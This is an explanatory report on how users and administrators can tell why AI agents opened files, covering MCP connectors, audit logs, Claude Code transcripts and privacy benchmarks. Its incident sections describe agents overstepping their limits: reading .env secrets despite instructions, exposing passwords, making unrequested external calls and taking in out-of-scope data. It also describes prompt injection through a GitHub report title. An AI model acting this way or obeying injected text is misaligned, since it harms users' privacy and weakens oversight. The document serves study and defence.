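# When users cannot tell why an AI agent accessed their files

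## What makes a computer's file access understandable?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. People use agents to sort email, book travel, write code and prepare documents, and most of this work requires opening the user's files and accounts. The agent usually chooses which ones to open as it works, so the user may not know which files it read. Someone who checks later may find a list of files with no reason given for opening any of them. These are problems of legibility, the usual term for how easily a person can tell what an agent did, on whose authority and why.

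Suppose a user asks an assistant to total October's travel expenses. The assistant searches the user's cloud storage for the word "reimbursement" and reads 41 files, one of which is a letter from a clinic. The total may well be correct, but the user could still reasonably want to know why the assistant read a medical letter to calculate travel expenses.

### How an agent reads a file

A language model only writes text, so it relies on the program around it to open files. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to read a file or search a mailbox, the program carries it out and returns the result. This kind of request is called a tool call. The program adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model has when it chooses its next action, including the user's request, the developer's instructions, earlier results and perhaps notes from previous sessions.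 The process then repeats, so once the assistant has read the clinic's letter, the letter is part of what the model uses to choose its next action.

To reach a mailbox or a cloud drive, an agent needs a connector, a link that lets it use an outside service or data store. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. Connectors can also start an agent. OpenAI's help page *Connected apps on ChatGPT* describes conversations that receive new messages from a channel in the workplace chat program Slack after the user has asked ChatGPT to monitor that channel. The trigger, the input that leads to an action, is in this case a message from somebody else, and the user may be asleep when it arrives.

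The evidence left after an agent accesses a file depends on which records were kept and who kept them. An audit log is a record of operations that an organisation keeps so that someone can check them later. It typically comes from the service that holds the files, and each line gives a time, an account, an operation and a file name. A trace is the step-by-step account of one agent run, with its tool calls and any stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" for what the user sees on screen, which can include the planned steps, descriptions of each action and its motive, summaries, citations and screenshots. Provenance is the set of recorded links from an action or result back to the inputs and earlier actions it came from.

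For the expense request, an audit log would contain the name of the clinic's letter. A trace might contain a sentence about looking for receipts. Provenance would show that the agent opened the letter because of a particular search result, and that it ran the search because of the user's request. It would also show whether any figure in the final total came from the letter.

### Four questions about any access

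"Why did it open that?" tends to run four questions together, and a good answer to one can leave the rest where they were.

It is mostly easy to say which files the agent opened, and the answer is a list of 41 names. What counts as opening a file is slightly unclear, though, because a search result that shows two lines from a file puts those lines into the context even if the agent never reads the rest.

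To understand the access, the user needs to know whether the files were opened by a person, by the agent, or by a second agent that the first one gave part of the job. If the agent works through the user's account, the storage service may record the user's name for all 41 files.

To understand why an assistant could read a file, a user needs to know which permissions allowed it, and there is often more than one. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's settings determine when it can read from a connected account or act in it, but that they grant no permissions at the provider's end and do not override an employer's workspace policies. So the assistant can read the clinic's letter only if both the storage provider and the assistant's own settings allow it. The user may have agreed to both weeks earlier, with some other task in mind. Telling the user "You gave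 it access to your whole drive" would then be true, but it would not explain why the assistant read the letter.

The purpose "to total the travel expenses" fits all 41 files equally well, but someone looking at the clinic's letter wants to know what caused the assistant to open that file and not the holiday photographs. The assistant searched for "reimbursement", the letter contains the word, and the assistant read what the search returned. This leaves open why it chose that word. It may have done so because expense forms generally use the word, or because the word appeared in a note from an earlier session or in a document that a stranger had sent to the user. The reason affects what the user should do next, since a search that was merely too broad can be narrowed, while a document that steers the agent towards medical letters is a security problem.

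### Software that already reads files unseen

When people double-click a document, they know which file they are opening, who is opening it, what gives them the right to open it, and why they want it. Nobody writes the reason down. If an employer later finds that a clerk opened a colleague's medical file, the log won't show why, but the employer can ask the clerk.

Many programs read files without the user clicking on anything, and did so long before AI agents existed. A search indexer reads the documents in the folders it covers and lists the words in them to make later searches quick. A virus scanner checks a file's contents for signs of malicious code when a program writes or opens it. A sync program reads a file when it changes and copies it to a server. On an ordinary laptop, all three may well have read the clinic's letter before the user installed an assistant, and very few users would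 have noticed.

Still, each of those reads can be explained in one sentence, such as "the letter was in an indexed folder" or "the letter had changed since the last copy." A programmer wrote the rule behind each read into the code, and it applies to every file alike. An expert can inspect the code or, where the vendor keeps it secret, change a file and watch what the program does. It can be hard to explain why a virus scanner flagged a particular file, since many scanners now use machine-learned classifiers, but the scanner still reads files according to a rule.

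An expert can also inspect an agent's code, but it is mostly a loop that sends the context to the model, runs the tool call the model returns, and adds the result to the context. This code is the same whether the agent opens a hotel bill or a letter from a clinic. Which file it opens depends on the text in the context at that moment and on how the model responds to that text. The response depends on billions of learned numbers, not on a rule that someone wrote.

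Repeating a request may not reveal much about why an agent opened a file. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model's outputs are probabilistic, and that even with the randomness turned off, an agent can take different steps on different runs because its surroundings change as it acts. In one example, an agent given the same request for a chart several times sometimes writes code to fetch the data from an online service and sometimes produces the data from memory. If a user repeats the expense request a month later to find out why the assistant opened the letter, the assistant might use a different search word and find a different set of files.

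A sceptic can reply that users have never understood their computers' file access. Most people could not say what their sync program reads or when. To open a single document, a word processor reads fonts, templates and settings files that the user has never heard of. On this view, an agent is one more process that users do not follow, and requiring it to account for every file holds it to a standard that no software has met.

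Ordinary users never understood their machines, and the comparison with older software only partly answers that point. Users of a sync program could rely on someone else's understanding. A researcher who takes the program apart once learns something that holds for every copy of that version, whenever it runs. Nobody can do the same for the user with the expense claim, because the agent's reason for opening the letter depended on the context it had on that occasion. If no one kept that context, even a very good expert cannot recover the reason.

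Whether a program selects which files to read also matters. An indexer reads everything in its folders, so it didn't single out the clinic's letter. The assistant read only 41 files out of perhaps thousands, and their contents can appear in what it writes next.

The objection still has some force, but part of it favours the agent, because much of an agent's context is ordinary language. A search word and a list of file names are far easier to follow than the compiled code of a virus scanner, so an agent with well-kept records could be easier to understand than the software people already put up with. The debate should therefore be about the quality of the records.

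### Where the idea comes from

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, with Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and Miles Brundage as lead authors, includes "legibility of agent activity" among its suggested practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. It argues that the more users know about what their agents do and how they reason, the more easily they can notice problems and step in, during the task or afterward. It suggests showing users the model's written reasoning and whatever the agent receives from tools and other agents, partly so that users can spot an outsider trying to manipulate the agent.

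OpenAI also proposed a ledger of the agent's actions. It presented this as a lighter measure than asking for approval each time, since a ledger can cover many more actions without slowing the work down. But it added that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. File access fits that condition badly. A user can delete a draft or cancel a booking, but once the assistant has read the clinic's letter, the user can't undo that and can only limit where the contents go next.

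The paper acknowledged that models sometimes do not rely on the reasoning they write out, that this reasoning can grow too long for anyone to follow, and that an agent that has to justify its actions afterwards is likely to make something up.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) addressed similar questions for those who have to govern AI agents. It assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logging as ways to learn "where, why, how, and by whom" agents are used. With that information, a regulator might know that a hospital uses agents for billing, but a patient there would still not know why one of them opened a particular letter.

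Later in 2024, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI described twelve problems of communication between people and agents. Five concern what the agent must convey to the user, three concern what the user must convey to the agent, and four affect communication in both directions. The framework came from research on human conversation, where two people need "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions that each knows the other shares. Bansal and colleagues linked OpenAI's legibility practice most closely to two of the problems, how an agent can help the user verify its behaviour and how the user can tell what the agent is currently doing.

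File access comes up in several places in their list. Users need to know what information an agent can reach, and they should always be able to restrict the background material it draws on. A single tool call may return a thousand PDF documents. More reporting doesn't solve the problem by itself. In one of their scenarios, an agent that manages social media accounts sends so many updates that its user misses the only one that mattered. After the task, though, they mainly want users to learn whether the agent reached the goal and whether it changed anything. Reading a letter changes nothing, so it is easy to leave out of a summary.

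### Consumer agents in late 2026

The agents these papers discussed were clumsy by present standards, and fairly few people had given one access to their email. That has changed quickly. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) reports that the user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, and the dot then works in the background on its own cloud computer, across the user's connected apps. At first, only business customers and subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use one. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month plan and to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user has given them access to.

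Meta's rival agent, Muse, also launched in September and is free for most uses. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can connect to and control a person's email, calendar or health information. On October 21, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Associated Press). That figure doesn't show how many of them have linked a mailbox or still use the agent every week, but even a modest fraction would mean millions of private archives open to an agent.

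Meta describes Muse's controls in its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*. People choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets, so they can, for example, let it read their mail but not send any. Muse keeps working after they close the app. A separate agent, the Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user for permission "when needed". Muse also checks with the user before sensitive actions, and Meta promises a "complete audit trail" of everything it has done and plans to do.

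The announcement's examples of sensitive actions are sending an email and making a purchase. Reading appears only among the choices that people make about a connected service. If Muse works as described, a user could ask it to total October's expenses and it would probably open the letter from the clinic without asking first. The user would have to find the letter in the audit trail afterwards. The announcement does not mention whether entries in the trail include a reason.

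## How does one request lead to files the user never named?

An agent usually reaches an unexpected file through a series of small steps, each of which makes sense given the one before. A user who finds a clinic's letter in the assistant's records may suspect that something went wrong, though often no single step was a mistake. The travel-expenses case is fictional, so it can include every step, even those a real user would never see.

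### From the expense request to the clinic's letter

1. The user asks for a total of October's travel expenses. The program puts the request into the context, along with the developer's instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The tools cover a cloud drive and a calendar, because the user connected both in the spring.
2. The assistant writes a short plan: find the receipts, add them up and check for gaps.
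3. It lists the top-level folders on the drive and finds one with the name "Travel".
4. It reads the three files in that folder, which are a hotel bill, a train ticket to Leeds and the employer's expense policy.
5. In the policy, the employer asks staff to claim taxis and meals on a "reimbursement" form. The folder has no taxi or meal receipts, so the assistant searches the whole drive for that word.
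6. The search returns 38 more files. Most have names like "Form 7", and one is "Letter 12 June".
7. The assistant reads all 38, which brings the count to 41. The letter turns out to be from a clinic that owes the user reimbursement for an overpaid bill.
8. In the same letter, the clinic confirms an appointment in Leeds on October 14. The train ticket is for that day, so the assistant opens the calendar to check whether the trip was for work. It was, so the ticket stays in the total and the letter contributes nothing to it.

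The user's request explains the first four steps fairly well. After that, the search word came from the employer's policy, and the calendar lookup came from the letter. The most accurate short answer to "Why did you open my letter?" would be "Because your employer's policy uses the word 'reimbursement'." That would confuse a user who didn't know the assistant had read the policy.

A more careful assistant could have searched only files from October, but it would have missed a taxi receipt that the user scanned in November. It could have asked which of the 38 files to read, though a list of names like "Form 7" wouldn't have helped the user much. Nothing in the name "Letter 12 June" suggested medical contents, and the assistant had to read the letter to find out that it was irrelevant.

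Data minimisation is the principle of collecting and using only the data a task requires. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives three reasons why this is harder for agents than for conventional software, and all three apply to the expense request. First, an agent has to work out what data a request in ordinary language requires. An accounting program can fetch the database rows marked "travel" and dated October, but the user's drive has no such labels. Second, the agent has to keep unneeded information out of its reasoning, and here the letter led the assistant to the calendar. Third, the agent should be granted few privileges, but nobody yet knows which data the task needs. The user couldn't have listed the right files in advance, since finding them was most of the job.

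### How tools reach the model

When the user typed the request, descriptions of the drive and calendar tools were already in the context. Many agents get these descriptions through MCP. A company makes its service available by running an MCP server, a program that responds to requests in the protocol's format. When the assistant's application connects, it requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry gives a name, a plain-language description and the format of the inputs. A cloud drive might offer a tool named "search_files", with the description "find files that contain a given word".

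The application puts these entries into the context, and the model uses the descriptions to choose a tool. When the model writes a tool call, the application forwards it to the server, which carries it out.

This list doesn't include the user's reason for connecting the service. If someone linked a calendar in the spring to arrange meetings, the calendar tools will still be on the list in October when the user asks for help with expenses. Each application's developers decide whether it hides some tools or asks for approval before a call, so two assistants connected to the same server may behave quite differently.

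MCP was originally meant to let Claude's desktop app connect to local files and simple tools, according to *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025). Samuel Colvin, one of the volunteers who maintain the protocol's Python software, told Olvera that developers previously had to build all of an agent's tools from scratch each time. Anthropic released MCP as open source, so anyone could write a server for it. By September 2025 there were hundreds of servers, for everything from cybersecurity tools to smart-home devices. OpenAI had adopted the protocol, and Microsoft planned to build it into Windows.

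Colvin said that the developers could have been "more deliberate" about authentication, which lets a service check that it is giving access to the right account. They were adding it by September 2025, but many servers did not yet support it. Its absence mattered less on a desktop, where the same person usually owned the files, ran the app and watched the screen, but across a company's services it can be hard to tell even whose agent made a request.

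### What lengthens the path

The expense request took eight steps in one session, with the user present throughout. Many agents have features that make the connection between a user's request and the files the agent opens less direct than this.

Coding agents usually have access to a shell, a text interface for giving commands to the operating system. One shell command can search every file in a project for a word. The trace shows a single tool call, though the computer may have opened thousands of files, and only the matching lines enter the model's context. "Which files did it read?" therefore has two reasonable answers, either all the files the command opened or only those with lines that reached the model.

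An agent can also hand part of a job to a second agent, often called a sub-agent. The expense assistant might tell one to "find all receipts in the mailbox". The sub-agent would work from that instruction, perhaps without the original request, and send back a summary. The main agent's context would contain the summary but probably none of the sub-agent's reasons for opening particular emails. Those would be in the sub-agent's trace, if anyone kept it.

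Stored memory can lead an assistant to open files because of something that happened months earlier. Suppose that in March the user was claiming medical costs, and the assistant saved a note that receipts are in the "Health" folder. In October the program adds that note to the context, and the assistant goes straight to the medical files, though nothing the user typed in October would explain why.

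A skill is a set of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when the task seems to call for it. Krebs on Security (2026) describes ClawHub, a public collection of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The skills let OpenClaw connect to and control other applications. An expense skill could include an instruction to check bank statements as well as receipts, and a user who installed it without reading it wouldn't know why the agent had opened the statements.

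*FORTIS* (2026) tests whether agents choose skills with more reach than a task needs, and whether they use broader tools than necessary when they follow a skill. In email, shopping and file tasks, it found that agents did both at substantial rates.

Some runs start when the user isn't there. A user may schedule a weekly expense report or set the agent to react to new messages. OpenClaw's developers designed it to start tasks on its own initiative, based on the information it has about the user's life. Other people can start a run too. Krebs on Security describes an agent that sorted incoming reports for the coding assistant Cline. Anyone with an account on the code-hosting site GitHub could start it by filing a report.

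That agent also shows how text inside a document can redirect a run. A model receives its instructions and its working material as text in the same context, and it can mistake one for the other. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. In January 2026 an attacker put an instruction in the title of a report to Cline, then exploited several other flaws. As a result, OpenClaw was installed on thousands of systems without their owners' consent.

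The programmer Simon Willison warns that attackers can steal private data through an agent that can read the data, takes in untrusted content, and can send information out. An expense assistant that reads emailed invoices and can send mail meets all three conditions. If a stranger's invoice contained instructions that led the assistant to open the clinic's letter, the user's request would explain why the run began but not why the assistant opened that file.

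### How often agents take more than they need

The first privacy tests for agents mostly checked what the agents disclosed. AgentDAM, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether an agent working on websites passes on personal data when it shouldn't. An assistant that read the clinic's letter but never mentioned it would pass. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) criticizes several earlier benchmarks for this and measures what agents take in.

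The researchers wrote 1,182 cases in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and customer support. Each is an ordinary task with synthetic records and no attacker, and the agent can complete it without accessing anything out of scope. They decided in advance which data each task required, then checked the results of the agent's tool calls for specific private items outside that set. In some cases the agent could request every field in a patient's record when it needed only two laboratory values. In others it could open an unrelated staff list, or a file whose name included a warning not to read it.

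All ten models took in out-of-scope data, from 7% of cases for a small Llama model from Meta to 52% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Models that completed more tasks generally took in more, with a rank correlation of 0.82. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 (about 86% each) and took in out-of-scope data in only 21% of cases, which suggests that a model can be competent without so much excess reading.

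These models are old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers also built each case around one temptation, so the rates don't measure how often agents overreach in normal use. The results do show that agents can overreach without any attack, and that telling them to be careful isn't enough, since defences written into the prompt removed only a small part of the overreach.

*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent benchmark that tested seven newer models, all Chinese, with 720 requests in areas such as banking, healthcare and email. The agent had six tools in each area, and two annotators marked the smallest set of tools each request needed. For example, a banking agent asked to check a balance needs only one call for the current account, so looking at recent transactions counts as excess.

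On average, the agents made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. The ratio of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for its successor, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed more needed tools than any other model, which makes its low ratio less impressive.

The wording of the request made the largest difference. Each task had a precise, a moderate and a vague version, all requiring the same tools. Agents kept almost entirely to those tools when the request was precise, but used about 2.7 times as much as necessary when it was vague. Changing the amount of randomness in the model's output had little effect.

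A vague request may justify a wider search. Someone who asks loosely about their money may be glad to hear about their savings too. Zhang, Wan and colleagues accept that their literal standard may differ from what a user would want, but the people they asked judged most of the extra calls unwanted or neutral, especially after precise requests. The expense request is between vague and precise, since it names a month and a type of cost but leaves the assistant to work out where to look.

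They also offer a simple account of why agents overreach. Let *p* be the probability that a task needs a particular tool. Calling a tool that turns out to be unnecessary has some cost, *a*, and leaving out a necessary one has another cost, *b*. The agent does best on average if it calls the tool whenever

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If missing a receipt is nine times as bad as reading a file unnecessarily, then under this rule the assistant would open any file with more than a one-in-ten chance of containing a receipt. Reading 38 files to find four receipts would be barely worthwhile.

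The researchers present this as an interpretation and do not claim to have found the calculation inside a model. It fits their results, including the finding that excess grows with the number of available tools, but more and more slowly. It also helps explain what is wrong with the assistant's behaviour for the user. The formula penalizes every unnecessary read equally, but the user may care a great deal about the clinic's letter and not at all about an old hotel bill.

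Exact permission lists substantially reduced the excess without making the agents miss more of the tools they needed, but someone has to know the right tools beforehand. As an alternative, the researchers had the model explain how the request justified each planned call, then removed unjustified calls before they ran. This reduced the excess, weighted by the kinds of personal data involved, by 43%. Asking for justifications without removing any calls reduced it much less.

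*Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) studies medical agents with a tool that returns details identifying a patient. It checks whether each call to the tool was necessary for the task and whether the details then appeared in the answer. It uses the term "silent access" for an unnecessary call that leaves no sign in the answer. The clinic's letter is a similar case. The study's standard is that every call must be necessary, a rule that a hospital might set for its agents. This is stricter than the law, so an unnecessary call may still be legal.

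Coding agents have a similar problem with unstated boundaries. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) opens with an example in which an agent asked to tidy a folder deletes the only copy of a set of passwords along with the rubbish. The study's point about testing agents applies to reading files as well as deleting them. If a test prompt states what the user has authorised, the agent only has to check its actions against that text, and the test no longer measures whether it can infer the limits itself. The study therefore uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for the passage on authorisation. The user in the expense example wrote no such passage, so the assistant had to infer where to stop.

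Users of coding agents have also reported unwanted file reads, many of them of ".env" files, where developers keep the passwords and keys a program needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects such complaints. In one, OpenAI's Codex read a ".env" file while exploring a project to fix a failing test. In another, Codex read files outside its working folder, although the user understood from the documentation that it couldn't.

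Telling an agent not to read a file doesn't always stop it. eve.gd's *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes how Claude read the .env file even though the instruction file written by a blogger's colleague told it not to. An instruction file only adds text to the context, so it may influence the model's next tool call but can't block it as a permission setting can.

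An agent may go beyond even a narrow request. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user reports asking Google's coding agent to repair some garbled text, change three button labels and add tests. According to the user, the agent exposed secrets stored on the computer and contacted outside services. The user had set it to accept every action automatically. Nobody can tell from complaints like these how often this happens, because people don't report the runs in which nothing odd happened.

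### Two reports from 2026

In July 2026 a Mac user complained on Reddit about a ChatGPT app update that had disrupted their project history. When the user asked where the missing projects were, ChatGPT gave the exact path to a folder on the Mac. Sohail (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Mac App Update Made The AI Agent Provide An Entire List*, reports that the app did not have Full Disk Access, the macOS permission that gives a program access to nearly all of a user's files. The user concluded that the app was indexing local files on its own and bypassing the system's protections.

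The path on the screen shows that the app knew where a folder was, but not that it had read anything inside or had looked before the user asked. Other Reddit users gave a more ordinary explanation, that an app can find the user's profile folder, where programs commonly keep their settings, unless the system confines it to a restricted area. macOS does require special permission for folders such as Documents. One commenter added that the new version of ChatGPT can run commands, so it could have listed the files as a person would in a terminal. Sohail cites OpenAI's general risk statement, where the company says the app can read and edit files in its workspace and ask for further access. The article contains no reply from OpenAI to the complaint itself.

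The ordinary explanation is more likely, because the app gave the path in answer to a question about where something was. But the commenters were also guessing. An app that had indexed the disk overnight could give the same answer as one that had listed a folder a second earlier. A timestamped record of the app's commands could distinguish the two, but nobody quoted in the article produces one.

In the second report, from November, a coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find a configuration file. It then collected all of the computer's variables and exposed working passwords (Udinmwen, 2026, *'I leaked secrets'*). The variables were presumably environment variables, which are named settings that an operating system passes to programs. Developers often store passwords in them. One short command prints the whole set, so an agent looking for a single missing setting can easily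 bring every password among them into its context. The expense assistant did something similar when it found no taxi receipts in the travel folder and searched the entire drive.

It is less clear what the assistant in the news story did. The article's summary describes a search for one missing file, but its headline describes an assistant that repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. These may be parts of one incident or two different ones. The headline also reports that the assistant admitted the leak, but a language model's admission is generated text that someone needs to check against a log. TechRadar, which published the story, tagged it with the name of a security product, NordLayer AI Scout, so a vendor may have contributed to the account.

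"Leaked" could mean that the passwords went to the model's provider as part of the context, or that an outsider obtained them. The company would have good reason to change its passwords in either case. If an outsider obtained them, it would also need to find out what the outsider had done with them.

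## Why do audit logs fail to show who acted, and for whom?

An audit log records which account performed each operation. That used to be nearly enough, because the account's owner had usually decided to open the file, and an investigator could ask them about it. An agent using the same account leaves much the same entries, but the owner may know nothing about them.

### Two entries for one letter

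The log that records access to the clinic's letter depends on where the assistant reads it. Suppose the user keeps work and private papers on an employer's OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, with synced copies on a Windows laptop. An assistant running on the laptop can read the local copy, and Windows can record that access. The laptop's log has no entry if the assistant instead uses a connector to read the letter on Microsoft's servers.

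Windows records file reads only if an administrator has turned on file-access auditing and marked the folder for it. Few people do this on a personal machine, because programs open files constantly and fill up the log. Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes OneDrive, has its own audit log for organisations, and Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API schema* lists its fields. The table compares the entries the two logs could hold for "Letter 12 June".

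| | Windows log (local copy) | Microsoft 365 log (through a connector) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Path on the laptop | ObjectId: path on the drive | Which files? |
| Operation | Type of access, such as "ReadData" | Operation: "FileAccessed" | Which files? |
| Account | The user's account and logon session | UserId and UserType: the user, "Regular" | Who? |
| Program | Name and number of the process | ClientAppName, if filled in | Who? |
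| Origin | The laptop itself | ClientIP: an internet address | Who? |
| Permission | The access used, but not the rule that allowed it | UniqueTokenId, if available | By what right? |
| Cause | Nothing | Nothing | Why? |

Both logs identify the file, though someone skimming 41 names would have no reason to stop at "Letter 12 June".

Audit logs are less reliable at showing who opened a file. Microsoft's schema requires every entry to name a user, but naming the application is optional. The IP address can also mislead, because for some services it belongs to a trusted application making the request for the user rather than to the user's device. Windows logs are more useful when the process that opened the file has the assistant's name. But an agent that works through a shell may appear under the name of the command it ran. An investigator would then have to trace that command back to the program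 that started it, using a second type of event that an administrator must also have switched on.

The cloud log's record of permission is at most an identifier for the access token, the data an application presents to show that it may use an account. Someone would have to look up what that token allowed and when the user agreed to it. Neither log has a field for the cause of the access.

### The agent under the user's name

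The account field names the user because, according to Microsoft, many existing agents use a person's credentials and permissions "as if the user is driving the agent's actions". An advantage of this arrangement is that the agent can see and do only what the user can.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards agency, warns that an agent running under a person's local account can impersonate that person. This undermines what security specialists call non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who performed an action. If the clinic's letter had belonged to a colleague, a user who had not opened it could not prove that the assistant had, and a user who had opened it could blame the assistant.

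The same post describes people giving agents their passwords. A service may then be unable to tell the agent from a human, however good its log is.

In March 2026, an administrator asked on Microsoft's support forum how to list only the files that people had opened, because the audit results were full of entries from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and other services (*Get Data on how users are accessing/Modifying files stored in SharePoint*, Monteiro, 2026). A Microsoft moderator replied that search crawlers, previews and Copilot's indexing all produce entries of the same record type, "exactly like a human user's access". The moderator suggested exporting everything and sorting it by the "user agent", a piece of text that identifies the browser or app.

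That would remove many of the automated entries, but the browser or app itself supplies the text, so an agent that operates an ordinary web browser would probably look like a person using one.

### What Copilot leaves behind

Copilot's own audit records are more informative than the file entries. According to Microsoft, the system writes a record when a user interacts with Copilot, and each record typically covers one prompt and its response. The record gives the user, the time and the application where the exchange took place. A field named AccessedResources lists the files and emails that Copilot accessed, each with its name, location, any sensitivity label and the action taken, such as "read". If a custom agent took part, the record can include the agent's name, identifier and version.

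If the expense assistant were Copilot, one "CopilotInteraction" record could list all 41 files. The ordinary file log has a separate "FileAccessed" entry for each file, with nothing connecting it to a prompt. A "CopilotInteraction" record is therefore good evidence that the files were read through Copilot, but it still lists the user as the account responsible. In the samples in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, the user type is 0, the code for a regular user.

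Microsoft describes the list of files in one place as everything Copilot accessed in response to the request, and in another as the files Copilot "used" to respond. The clinic's letter clearly fits the first description but perhaps not the second, because it contributed nothing to the total. One of the sample records, from a session in Word, has an empty list of accessed resources and names the open document in a different field, Contexts. A reviewer who searched only the list of accessed resources would miss the document.

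The user's request isn't in the record either. The Messages field contains an identifier for the prompt and another for the response, but no text. To read the prompt, an administrator has to use Microsoft's Content Search, a tool for monitoring AI use, or a Microsoft programming interface that returns the body of each message. A reviewer who can search the audit log may not have access to any of these tools.

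If the reviewer had the prompt, they would know that the user had asked for a total of October's travel expenses. That would explain why Copilot started looking, but not why it searched for "reimbursement". None of the common fields listed in Microsoft's documentation records the terms of a file search or the document that suggested them.

One field can help identify the cause. Each listed file can have a flag showing whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection attack in it. If a stranger's invoice had steered the assistant and the software had detected the attack, the invoice would be flagged. If the software had missed the attack, the invoice would be unflagged, like a harmless file.

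Some activity never reaches the log. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, some accesses through Copilot left no audit entry until Microsoft fixed a flaw on August 17, 2025. *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that Microsoft did not notify customers. An organisation may therefore still rely on older logs without knowing they are incomplete.

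Other gaps come from billing and product limits. Microsoft includes audit records for its own AI applications in the standard service, but charges by the record for interactions with other companies' AI applications. An organisation gets these records only if it has enabled this billing, and it keeps them for 180 days. Microsoft also offers a report on which agents use a company's SharePoint and OneDrive sites. The report covers at most 28 days and draws on the same audit data, which "may not include every audit event", according to Microsoft's *Monitor agent access to SharePoint and OneDrive*.

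### What administrators see of a Claude Code session

A session transcript can supply much of the information missing from the audit log. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often runs on a developer's own machine. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that organisations on the Claude Enterprise plan could retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions through the Compliance API, an interface for auditors and security teams. The same change covered Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. *Securing Claude Code* (2026), published by The Hacker News, dates this access to August 2026.

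According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a transcript contains, in order, the user's prompts, Claude's responses, the tool calls and the text of the results. If the expense assistant had been Cowork, a reviewer could see that the employer's policy entered the context before the assistant searched for "reimbursement". The reviewer could then work out fairly easily why the assistant probably opened the clinic's letter, which no field in the Microsoft log makes possible.

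Anthropic makes these transcripts from the requests that reach its servers and collects nothing else from the laptop. A transcript therefore shows what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". If Claude searches a project with a shell command, the transcript contains the command and the matching lines, but not a list of the files the computer opened.

Even material that did reach Anthropic can be absent from the transcript:

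- Images and PDFs appear only as a short note that the content is not shown. If the clinic's letter went to the model as a PDF, a reviewer could not read it in the transcript.
- Claude's "thinking", the text that the model generates before its visible response, is always left out.
- The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, is also left out, as are the descriptions of the available tools and the settings of MCP servers. The reviewer can't check whether an instruction there sent Claude to the file, or whether a narrower tool was available.
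- Long tool inputs and results stop at 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer requests more, up to about one megabyte.

The transcript can also make it unclear who gave an instruction. Project instruction files appear as ordinary user content, and text from a skill can too, with nothing to separate it from what the user typed. If a colleague wrote a skill that tells the agent to check the "Health" folder for receipts, a reviewer might read that line as the user's own request.

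The interface does not return Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, use a Claude Console API key, or go through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. It also omits local sessions covered by an agreement that Anthropic will retain no data. So if two developers at the same company do the same work with the same agent, there may be a transcript for only one of them.

When a Cowork task runs in the cloud on a schedule, Anthropic records an agent as the session's owner and, when available, the person who started the run. Each run is a separate session, and no field contains the task's name or schedule.

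Anthropic points to OpenTelemetry for recording some of what happens on the device. OpenTelemetry is a common format for sending program activity to a company's own logging system. The logs can include file paths and machine details, but they shorten tool inputs and, by default, record little of what the tools returned. A company that wants the conversation as well as the local activity would have to keep both records and match them.

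The Hacker News argues that activity logs alone cannot show whether an agent's access was legitimate. The article relies on data from Token Security, a vendor in this field, so it has a commercial angle, but the argument is sound. A transcript might show that the agent used a password from a settings file, but not whether anyone meant the agent to have it. A transcript interface also cannot help with an agent that nobody has connected to it. In a survey that Token commissioned of 418 IT and security professionals, 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, even though 68% rated their visibility into agents as high.

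### One task, several companies

The expense request could leave entries in a Microsoft log for the drive, a Google log for the calendar and an Anthropic transcript for the model. Microsoft's schema has an optional CorrelationId that can link one user's actions across Microsoft 365 services, but Google would have no reason to record it. The investigator then has to match entries by account, file name and time. This works fairly well if the user ran one task that morning, but badly if three agents were working in the same account.

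The problem grows with the size of the organisation. Jason Keirstead, a security strategist whom Olvera interviewed, imagined a company where 100,000 employees' machines all connect to different systems through MCP. He called identity traceability there "a total disaster". He compared this with older automation, where a company gives a bot its own account and the bot does the same thing every day.

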